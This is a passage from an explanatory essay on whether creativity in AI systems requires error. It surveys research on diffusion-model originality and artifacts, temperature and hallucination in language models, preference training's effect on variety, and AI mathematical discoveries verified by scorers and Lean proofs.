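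A masked model can also produce something new when its network makes perfect predictions from the whole image. If the program reveals one pixel at a time, the visible pixels always match at least one training image, so the result is a copy. If it reveals two pixels at once and chooses their colors independently, it may make one black and the other white, a combination found in neither training image.

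### Whether missing the target is an error

This error is a deviation from a training objective, one of the five kinds of error. Randomness doesn't explain the new images, because a generator using the perfect score starts from the same random noise and produces only copies of its training images. Random slips would also differ from one network to the next, but *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* notes that networks with different designs produce nearly identical images. The error isn't a false belief either, because a picture of a nonexistent face is not a false claim unless someone presents it as a photograph of a real person.

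The process is associative in the limited sense that it matches patches by similarity, but it is hardly loose. The local score is the best possible estimate for a network that has access to only a small patch. A programmer could also generate new images by running Kamb and Ganguli's formula directly. That program would have no training objective to miss and would do exactly what she wrote it to do.

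Whether to call the deviation an error depends on the target. Kamb and Ganguli describe originality as a failure to reach the training objective, while Bechara and colleagues conclude that creativity is "not a failure to learn the data". Both descriptions are accurate. A developer who trains a network on 1,000 faces wants it to produce faces in general, so a network that only reproduced those 1,000 would defeat her purpose.

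In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) show how a network can get closer to what the developer wants by not fitting its training sample exactly. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. With a network of fixed size, good new images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 3 million steps for 10,000 images. Between these points, the network has learned a smooth approximation to the score for the whole population of faces, but not yet the fine detail specific to the sample. A developer who stops training in that interval gets new faces, and more data makes the interval longer.

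In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that larger networks, which have more room to store the training images, matched the perfect score better on noisy versions of those images but departed further from it elsewhere. Generation soon leads into those other regions, where training has given the network almost no guidance. When Song and colleagues trained networks to match the same score over a wider region, the networks began to copy training images. It remains unclear why networks extrapolate so well with so little guidance.

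However, most ways of missing the target don't produce useful new images. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained slightly different versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, made fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied the training faces, and one that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which carry information through the network, made the faces blurry, even though each pixel depended on as large an area as in the standard version. Levine and Weiss conclude that locality alone can't explain creativity, and that a network succeeds only when its built-in tendencies suit the images.

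Those tendencies may come partly from the training images. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that networks rely on nearby pixels because those pixels are correlated in the training images, not because of the convolutional design. If they are right, the network misses its training target partly because it has learned a real correlation in the images.

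The case therefore gives only limited support to the claim that systems built like today's must make errors to be creative. These networks must miss their training target to produce anything new, but that doesn't require them to output false statements or fail to do what their designers want.

### When the patchwork goes wrong

The same process also produces visible faults. Kamb and Ganguli's clothing networks made trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms, and the formula predicted the same faults in the same images. Late in generation, each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can start to form a plausible leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

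So the independence that lets a generator combine a collar from one photograph with a sleeve from another also lets it add an extra sleeve. But a generator doesn't have to make a fixed number of faults for each new image. *One Small Step in Latent, One Giant Leap for Pixels* (2025) describes an automated check of 100 images at each of three sizes. It found faults, such as merged limbs and wrong numbers of limbs, in none of the images 1,024 pixels wide, 9% of those 2,048 pixels wide and 19% of those 4,096 pixels wide. The check did not measure originality, but there is no obvious reason why the smallest images should have been less original.

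Some remedies target the cause of the faults. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* reports that local networks, which process each part of an image using only its surroundings, are bound to fail only during a narrow stage of generation. It proposes using a network that processes the whole image for that stage alone. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) links malformed hands to instability in certain regions of the space of images a model can produce. Human annotators found that its correction reduced such faults more than the alternatives did.

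Researchers need a way to tell a fault from a welcome novelty. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts fingers and treats a hand with four or six as faulty. *RODS* (2025) applies a more general test and treats any detail that no real image would have as a fault. Neither test settles every case, since some people have six fingers and an illustrator may want an alien hand.

The tests can also miss the most serious mistakes. *RODS* warns that a model trained mainly on healthy patients may remove a tumour from a medical scan or add a lesion the patient doesn't have. The altered scan might look entirely realistic but give a doctor false information about that patient.

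## Experiments on hallucination, variety and creativity in language models

Language models make statements that can be false, so they are better than image generators for testing for a link between creativity and falsehood. Researchers can score the same model on writing stories and answering trivia questions, then change something about the model and see whether the two scores change together.

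### Temperature

The easiest thing to change is the temperature. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) A program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give the conversion as

probability of word *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

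where *z*ᵢ is the word's score and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is" with one of three words, and it gives Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%. At a temperature of 2, the program takes the square roots of these probabilities (0.837, 0.447 and 0.316) and divides each root by their total, 1.6. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities instead of taking their square roots.

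| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

The chance of a wrong capital rises from 9% at the lowest temperature to 48% at the highest. But suppose the sentence is "The moon hung over the town like a" and the three words are "coin", "lantern" and "tooth", with the same probabilities. Then a higher temperature gives more varied similes and no errors. Whether randomness produces falsehood depends on how many of the possible continuations are acceptable. Mohsin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a model that lacks knowledge and a sentence that has several good endings.

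Raising the temperature adds variation without adding sightedness, because it never changes how words rank by probability. If "tooth" is the best simile but an unlikely one, a higher temperature makes it appear more often, but does the same for a bad word that was equally unlikely.

People still often treat temperature as a control for creativity. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, for example, describes low settings as conservative and high ones as fostering creative responses. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested this idea by giving the prompt "Write a story." to Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five stories from a set of 31. To judge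 novelty, they compared each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely word.

For each one-unit increase in temperature, the stories' novelty rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and their clarity fell by about 0.24. Going from 0 to 2 therefore raised novelty by about 0.6 points and lowered clarity by about half a point. Temperature had no reliable relationship with how typical the stories were or how well their sentences held together. The estimates are rough because they come from 31 stories written by one model from one prompt, but they give little support to the idea that temperature controls creativity.

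Stronger randomness makes the text incoherent. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, had a smaller Llama model respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two other language models ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity. One put the response generated at 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and the other did so on all 500. The 0.8 response came first slightly more often than the 0.3 response. Three of the researchers ranked a sample of 150 without knowing the temperatures, and also put the 1.5 response last almost every time. All the judges were told to penalise incoherence, which partly explains this result. But the text generated at 1.5 was also close to noise, with 88% of its words drawn from outside the model's 200 most likely.

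Peeperkorn and colleagues limited the model to the 50 most likely words at each step, which probably explains why their stories stayed readable at a temperature of 2. Such a limit acts as a crude check because it excludes very unlikely words before they can appear in the text.

Studies of other tasks mostly find that raising the temperature increases variety but not usefulness. In *LLM Discussion* (2024), higher temperatures made lists of unusual uses for objects more diverse but not more creative, and at 1.6 and above the model produced unrecognisable symbols. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible relationship between temperature and convergent creativity. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), a model proposed more diverse molecules as the temperature rose. The share that met the requirements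 held steady at moderate temperatures but fell noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored texts for both originality and quality. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences in a text that never occur in the model's training data, and used another model to score quality. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, a text that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18. As they raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2, the combined score rose and then fell, and the best temperature differed from task to task.

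These studies measured coherence, quality or success at a task more than truth. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) looked at hallucinations directly and sorted them into "intelligent" ones, which contain a useful idea, and defective ones. As the temperature varied between 0.4 and 1, the mix of the two changed, but the overall balance between innovation and factuality stayed largely stable.

### Correct answers from unfinished layers

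A language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the one below. Normally only the last layer's output determines the next word. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) used a technique that lets a model answer from an earlier layer. They expected the output of early layers to be less certain and therefore more varied, and they measured creativity and hallucination at each layer.

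He and colleagues used four Llama models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They kept only questions with at least three accepted answers, 600 from TriviaQA and 256 from Natural Questions, and asked each layer every question 50 times.

The hallucination score was the share of the 50 answers that were wrong. A program grouped correct answers with nearly the same meaning, and the creativity score was the number of groups. If 30 answers were correct and fell into three groups, and the other 20 were wrong, the layer scored 3 for creativity and 40% for hallucination.

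Both scores rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1, and the larger models tended to score higher on both. The models came from three generations of Llama, though, so they differed in more than size. He et al. conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination. They then gave each layer a combined score that weighted creativity and accuracy equally. The best layer was often well before the last. In the 7-billion-parameter model it was layer 8 of 32, though in the 8-billion-parameter model it was layer 30.

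Under this definition, however, wrong answers never add to creativity. If a checker deleted every wrong answer from the 50, hallucination would fall to zero and the creativity score would stay the same. The two scores rise together because a generator that spreads its answers more widely produces more distinct right answers as well as more wrong ones. This is evidence that the generator has to make wrong guesses to find variety, but not that those guesses have to reach the user.

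The answers counted as creative are also already on a published list, and some may be different names for the same thing. He et al. acknowledge that their definition is narrow and doesn't fully account for novelty and originality.

### Three ways of reducing hallucination

If creativity depended on hallucination, methods that reduce hallucination should reduce creativity as well. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this result and didn't find it. They tested three methods:

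- **Chain of Verification.** The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them, and then revises the draft.
- **Decoding by Contrasting Layers.** The program subtracts an early layer's scores for the next word from the final layer's scores. If an early layer favours Sydney as the capital of Australia and later layers move towards Canberra, the subtraction strengthens Canberra.
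- **Retrieval-augmented generation.** A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

They ran five models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 199 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Each problem comes with about 30 correct human solutions, and harder versions of the test forbid up to five programming techniques. Three of the models also revised stories to satisfy between 7 and 39 requirements. They used retrieval only in the coding test, because there was no obvious collection of documents to search when revising a story.

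To measure divergent creativity in code, Banerjee and colleagues counted techniques. If *M* is the set of techniques in the model's program and *H* is the set that appears in any of the human solutions, the score is

(number of techniques in *M* but not in *H*) / (number of techniques in *M*).

For stories, they multiplied the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were not repeats. For example, shares of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 give a score of about 0.84. The table shows how much each method changed these scores compared with the same model without it.

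| Method | Coding | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Up to about +12.5% in the smallest model, +2% to +4% in two others, −3% to +2% in Mistral | About +5% to +8% in the Llama models, +2% in Mistral |
| Contrasting layers | Mostly between −2.5% and −0.5% | About −8% in the smallest model, −3% to −2% in the others |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

These changes are relative, so a coding score of 0.200 that rose by 12.5% would become 0.225. The methods had little effect on convergent creativity, which for code means the share of programs that work and avoid every forbidden technique.

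The coding score for divergent creativity does not require a working program. A program that uses five techniques, one of which appears in no human solution, scores 0.2 even if it crashes immediately. A model could raise its score by adding a pointless step. Similarly, a list of random words would get nearly full marks on the story score. Both scores measure newness, which is only one part of creativity.

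Banerjee and colleagues also did not measure hallucination itself, but relied on earlier evidence that the three methods reduce it. If verification had caught many errors in the programs, more programs should have worked. The flat results for convergent creativity suggest that it caught few. The experiment therefore shows only that three procedures designed to reduce hallucination have no common effect on variety, not that creativity survives when hallucination falls. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the gain from verification arose because questioning a draft leads a model to explore alternatives, but they did not isolate the cause.

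In a follow-up, Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would be divergently creative, using only programs that worked and obeyed the restrictions. Activity in the early layers predicted this best. That may explain why contrasting layers reduces variety, since the method subtracts what an early layer contributes. When they strengthened the five most predictive layers and weakened the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall. They call these results preliminary, and they tested only one model on stories.

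### Disabling the parts that support creative writing

The experiments so far compare scores for what models write. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause inside two models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

Their main method was ablation, which means disabling part of a network to find out what it does. Glazer and colleagues replaced a part's output with its average over many inputs, so that it contributed the same thing whatever the model was reading. They treated two kinds of part separately. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and blocks known as MLPs process each word's representation further. Removing a whole MLP block damaged the model too much, so they divided each block into quarters. The experiment then had four steps:

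1. They disabled each part in turn and measured how far the model's scores fell on two tests of story writing.
2. They combined the two rankings and picked the ten parts whose loss hurt creativity most.
3. They disabled these parts one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.
4. They compared the changes in accuracy with those from disabling 200 randomly chosen parts.

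Disabling several of the ten parts raised accuracy on both sets of questions far more than disabling random parts did. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so the models were not damaged in general. Their answers were also about as long as before.

Some of the corrected errors look like clear cases of mistaken association. Asked for the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, Llama had answered "Greedo", another alien from the same films. With one attention head disabled, it answered "Jabba the Hutt". Asked for Joan Jett's backing group, it had named the Runaways, her earlier band, but with the head disabled it correctly named the Blackhearts. These errors resemble the critical lures in the word-list test of false memory. Other corrections are less impressive. Asked how many members Nigeria's House of Representatives has, Llama had replied that the country has a unicameral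 legislature. Disabling the head led it to give the number, 360, but at least part of that improvement was that it answered the question at all.

Glazer and colleagues then tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern of activity to the network while it writes. To find a pattern for creativity, they asked for 50 pairs of short stories, with both stories in a pair using the same three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". They asked for one story to be straightforward and the other to be novel, and for the novel one they ruled out the obvious plot, such as filling up at a petrol station. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of stories as a "creativity direction", which they could add to push the model towards creative writing or subtract to push it away.

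The strongest push away from creativity raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 50.2% to 54.2% in one model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in the other. The strongest push towards creativity lowered it to 44.0% and 33.8%.

Their main measure of creativity was surprise, the average distance in meaning between one sentence of a story and the next. Steering the models away from creativity cut surprise by about a quarter in both. Steering them towards it raised surprise by only 12% in one and 5% in the other, and at some intermediate settings the stories scored slightly below the unsteered ones. Steering towards creativity therefore reduced accuracy considerably but increased surprise only slightly and unevenly.

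To compare creativity with hallucination, Glazer and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between the model's activity when it answered trivia questions wrongly and when it answered them correctly. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite directions.

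As a control, they built a direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, so two directions do not automatically have a high positive similarity. Film reviews have no obvious connection with creative writing, so the larger negative value in Qwen suggests that directions in that model can be related for reasons nobody has identified.

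The results are also limited because both models are small by current standards. The surprise measure gives high scores to abrupt changes of subject, whether or not they make a good story, although earlier research found that it agrees well with expert judgments. The effects of steering did carry over to other tests. Llama's score for unusual uses of objects rose from 19.3 to 28.6, but its score barely changed on the Divergent Association Task, which involves listing unrelated words. That task is a doubtful measure of creativity, since *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) found that no family of models beat a baseline involving no creativity, at any temperature tested.

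Glazer and colleagues also report only the ablations that clearly beat the random control. Even if none of the ten parts had a special connection with accuracy, there would be a 40% chance that at least one landed in the top 5% of the random results. The reported gains are well beyond that range, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. More importantly, some of the ten parts did not stand out, so disabling them apparently gives no unusual gain in accuracy, even though they support creative writing.

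### A shared mode or a necessary link

Glazer and colleagues describe the trade-off as a structural property of how these models represent and generate text. Their claim is about present models, and the ablations are fairly good evidence for it in the two they tested, but not enough to show that a creative system has to hallucinate.

A simpler explanation is that the models have something like a fiction mode. When someone asks for an unusual story, inventing things is the right response, as Glazer and colleagues point out. The creativity direction may therefore represent making things up at least as much as producing something new and valuable. Pushing a model in that direction while it answers trivia questions would then produce invented answers, but these errors wouldn't show that creative work requires a model to get facts wrong when it answers factual questions.

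The cosine similarities show that the creativity and hallucination directions overlap only partly, so it may be possible to separate them. Removing the component along the hallucination direction would leave about 67% of the creativity direction's length in Qwen and about 72% in Llama. An obvious next experiment is to steer with only the remainder and see whether the stories become more creative while accuracy holds steady. If every such attempt failed across many models, a necessary link between creativity and hallucination would begin to look plausible. Glazer and colleagues leave open whether a future design could separate the two kinds of processing.

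Mohsin and colleagues take the opposite view and state the trade-off as an equation,

*A* + *αC* = *κ*,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is creativity, *α* is the weight on creativity and *κ* is the model's total capacity. With *α* at 1, a gain of 0.1 in creativity must cost 0.1 in accuracy. But this result follows only because the equation fixes the total in advance. Mohsin and colleagues call it a natural framework and do not derive it from how a model works. They also argue that a model has to leave its training distribution to produce anything new and that doing so creates the risk of falsehood. The risk is real, but a statement can be both missing from the training data and true.

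The total isn't the same for all models. Padmakumar and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, on practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. Quality, which here mostly means whether the solution would work, rose from 0.278 in the version with 1 billion parameters to 0.458 in the version with 7 billion. Originality, measured as the share of five-word sequences that did not occur in the training data, also rose slightly, from 0.505 to 0.520.

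This fits the argument from search, in which a more sighted generator can offer the same variety with fewer wrong guesses.

### What preference training does to variety

Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further to behave as an assistant. An important part of this is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

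*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares models before and after alignment training on tasks that call for unpredictable output. When asked for a random number, the aligned models chose 7 disproportionately often. In rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some situations, which an observant opponent could exploit. In creative writing, they produced pleasant text at the expense of originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

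The loss can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and they chose the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between scores was over 14. By the temperature formula, that gap makes one option more than a million times as likely as another at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 would hardly help, because the ratio would still be about 1,100 to 1.

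One cause seems to be the preferences of the people who compare answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that they tend to favour answers that already had a high probability under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. A model that learned people's preferences perfectly would learn the bias too. Training then pushes the model towards the most preferred answers, so a slight preference for a familiar joke over an equally good strange one can leave a model that nearly always tells the familiar joke. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a study that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data rather than to the text the models first learned from.

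Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, avoids some of this without retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a way of avoiding the collapse in variety. If it works, the alternatives were still in the model, and preference training had only made them unlikely to appear when someone asks for a single answer.

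Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of its main results. The original study's best-known example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in several ways, including by labelling what each response compares time to, and each check contradicted it.

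Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. The original study compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, but two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, whereas the original study had called for changes to training. Their work does not settle whether the "hivemind" is real.

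Further training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers, without preference data, could leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. More of the same training brought the variety closer to the target in both cases.

Padmakumar and colleagues even found that OLMo was more original after training on examples and preference training than in its base version. They scored quality from 0 to 1 and again measured originality as the share of five-word sequences that do not occur in the training data.

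| Task | Quality, base | Quality, further trained | Originality, base | Originality, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.394 | 0.617 | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Practical problems | 0.458 | 0.620 | 0.520 | 0.559 |

This result comes from a single pair of models, and the largest gain was in poetry, where the prompts closely match the format of the further training. It need not conflict with West and Potts's result, because each poem can contain more phrases that nobody has written before while a thousand of the model's poems become more alike. That change would help a reader who wants one good poem but not a scientist who wants a thousand different hypotheses, who would be worse off.

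The loss of variety also shows that a model's answers can vary little whether they are right or wrong. A model that always answers 7 when asked for a random number has said nothing false. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Liu found that after preference training, models asked the same question repeatedly gave answers that all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions. Users want this consistency when a question has one true answer and the model gives it. If the model repeats a misconception instead, it hallucinates on every attempt with no variety in its answers.

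### Guessing and ability

The number of false answers a model gives depends on both how many questions it can answer correctly and how often it guesses wrongly on the rest. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and the other on 5%, the first gives 24 false answers and the second gives two. A model that can answer 95 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives three false answers, fewer than the five from a model that can answer 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest.

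If ability required guessing, the models that guess most should do best on hard problems. Even if they did, success on problems with known answers would be weak evidence of creativity. A model that rarely guesses about facts might also withhold speculative ideas, or it might offer them freely and label them as speculation. To find out, someone would have to change how readily a single model says "I don't know" and ask experts to judge its ideas on open problems.

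## AI discoveries made by guessing and checking

AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics and cryptography, and some developers have published accounts of how the systems did it. These accounts show what kinds of mistakes the systems made along the way and which mistakes reached the public.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combines a language model with a program that scores the model's proposals. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, in each of several dimensions. No three different points in the set can have coordinates that add up to a multiple of 3 in every dimension. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break this rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

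Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 of them. *X-evolve* (2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 points at about 10⁷⁷⁹, far too many to try. FunSearch searches for programs that build cap sets instead:

1. Researchers write a procedure that builds a cap set by adding points one at a time in order of priority. They also write a program that scores the result.
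2. The language model writes a short Python program that gives each point a priority.
3. FunSearch runs this program and scores the set it produces.
4. FunSearch discards programs that crash or take too long, and stores the others in a database.
5. The language model receives some of the better programs and writes new ones based on them.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes how this loop eventually produced a cap set of 512 points. The set is easy to check because any two points determine the only third point that would complete a forbidden trio. A computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

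*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes FunSearch as a form of enumerative search, which generates possible answers and tests each one, and notes that the model did not find a winning program immediately. Still, the model's guesses were better than random. The FunSearch researchers could not find certain related sets, which mathematicians use to build cap sets in higher dimensions, when they replaced it with random changes to programs or with a different language model. The model's training data apparently included nothing specific to cap sets, so its advantage probably came from general patterns it had learned from useful code.

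According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers also improved FunSearch's search by noticing symmetries in its solutions and restricting it to sets with those symmetries. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, can work on code in any programming language. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The language model then alters some of the better programs, a step that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to mutation in natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only top-ranked, correct programs return to the database. AlphaEvolve also keeps programs of different lengths and complexity, which makes it less likely to get stuck improving a single design.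 Researchers have used it to prove new limits on how closely an efficient program can approximate the best route in the travelling salesman problem.

In both systems, a bad program uses some computing time and is then discarded. The method works only if someone can write the scorer.

### Formal proof checking

A computer can easily check a cap set, and examples that are just as easy to check have disproved some famous conjectures. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, was that a function built from polynomials must be reversible if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is constant and not zero. In 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, found a counterexample short enough for the mathematician Levent Alpöge to fit into one social media post. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that the counterexample's determinant is always −2, but the function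 isn't reversible because it sends several points to the same place.

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single example can prove them. The strongest checker for these theorems is a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from its axioms and the earlier steps. Lean applies the same check whether the proof came from a mathematician or from a model that often hallucinates.

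In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reads this as the cost per solution and notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it spent as much on without success.

A much larger release in October gives a partial answer. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, so it published nothing on more than 90% of the problems. This is the best available failure rate, but it counts problems rather than candidate solutions. The model may have tried one wrong proof or thousands on each unsolved problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27%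 as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A machine can make this kind of ordinary calculation error without any loose association.

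Lean guarantees only the formal statement, which may be narrower than the paper's claim. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that Lean accepted one counterexample, while the papers claim that infinitely many exist. A reader who knows only that the result "passed Lean" could easily assume that the check covered the larger claim.

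The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how much people already rely on this kind of checking. The conjecture was about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It was that walking along the edges from one corner to any other never takes more steps than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. OpenAI's model disproved it in November 2026 by constructing shapes that need more steps. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate.

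The model can't have found these shapes by trying polytopes one after another, as FunSearch tried programs. Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest one as 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a figure she got from an AI model. If that is roughly right, nobody could write down the coordinates of a single corner. The model had to find a general construction and prove that it works. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human guidance, so the number of failed attempts is unknown.

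### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the textbook method. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that the exponent is at most about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered that limit to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

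OpenAI's model proved that the exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. For two tables with 10,000 rows each, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes 10¹² operations, a method with an exponent of 9/4 takes 10⁹, and one with an exponent of 2 would have taken 10⁸.

The first half of the result is that matrix multiplication methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist. OpenAI released a bound just under 2.258 in late September and reached 9/4 on October 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Human researchers then gave their own proofs of the upper bound and extended it to other number systems. Shpilka also wrote out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

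The second half, released on November 24, is that no method can do better. This is harder to check because it covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so testing can't establish it. The 111-page proof starts from the assumption that some algorithm beats 9/4. Such an algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a companion result limits how far these networks can be compressed. Repeated compression would exceed that limit, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

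Creative thinking may require considering false statements, and a proof by contradiction like this one deliberately starts from one. But the proof assumes this statement without asserting it, and the conclusion is true.

Lean checked that the exponent is 9/4 for every number system of the relevant kind. The formal version leaves out division, which the manuscript's theorem allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. Maier does not say how many attempts failed. He suggests that human progress stalled near 2.37 for so long because most people were aiming for the wrong value.

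### Two attacks by the same model

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic methods. They come close to a controlled comparison because the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, found both, and each cost roughly $100,000, but one was far easier to check than the other.

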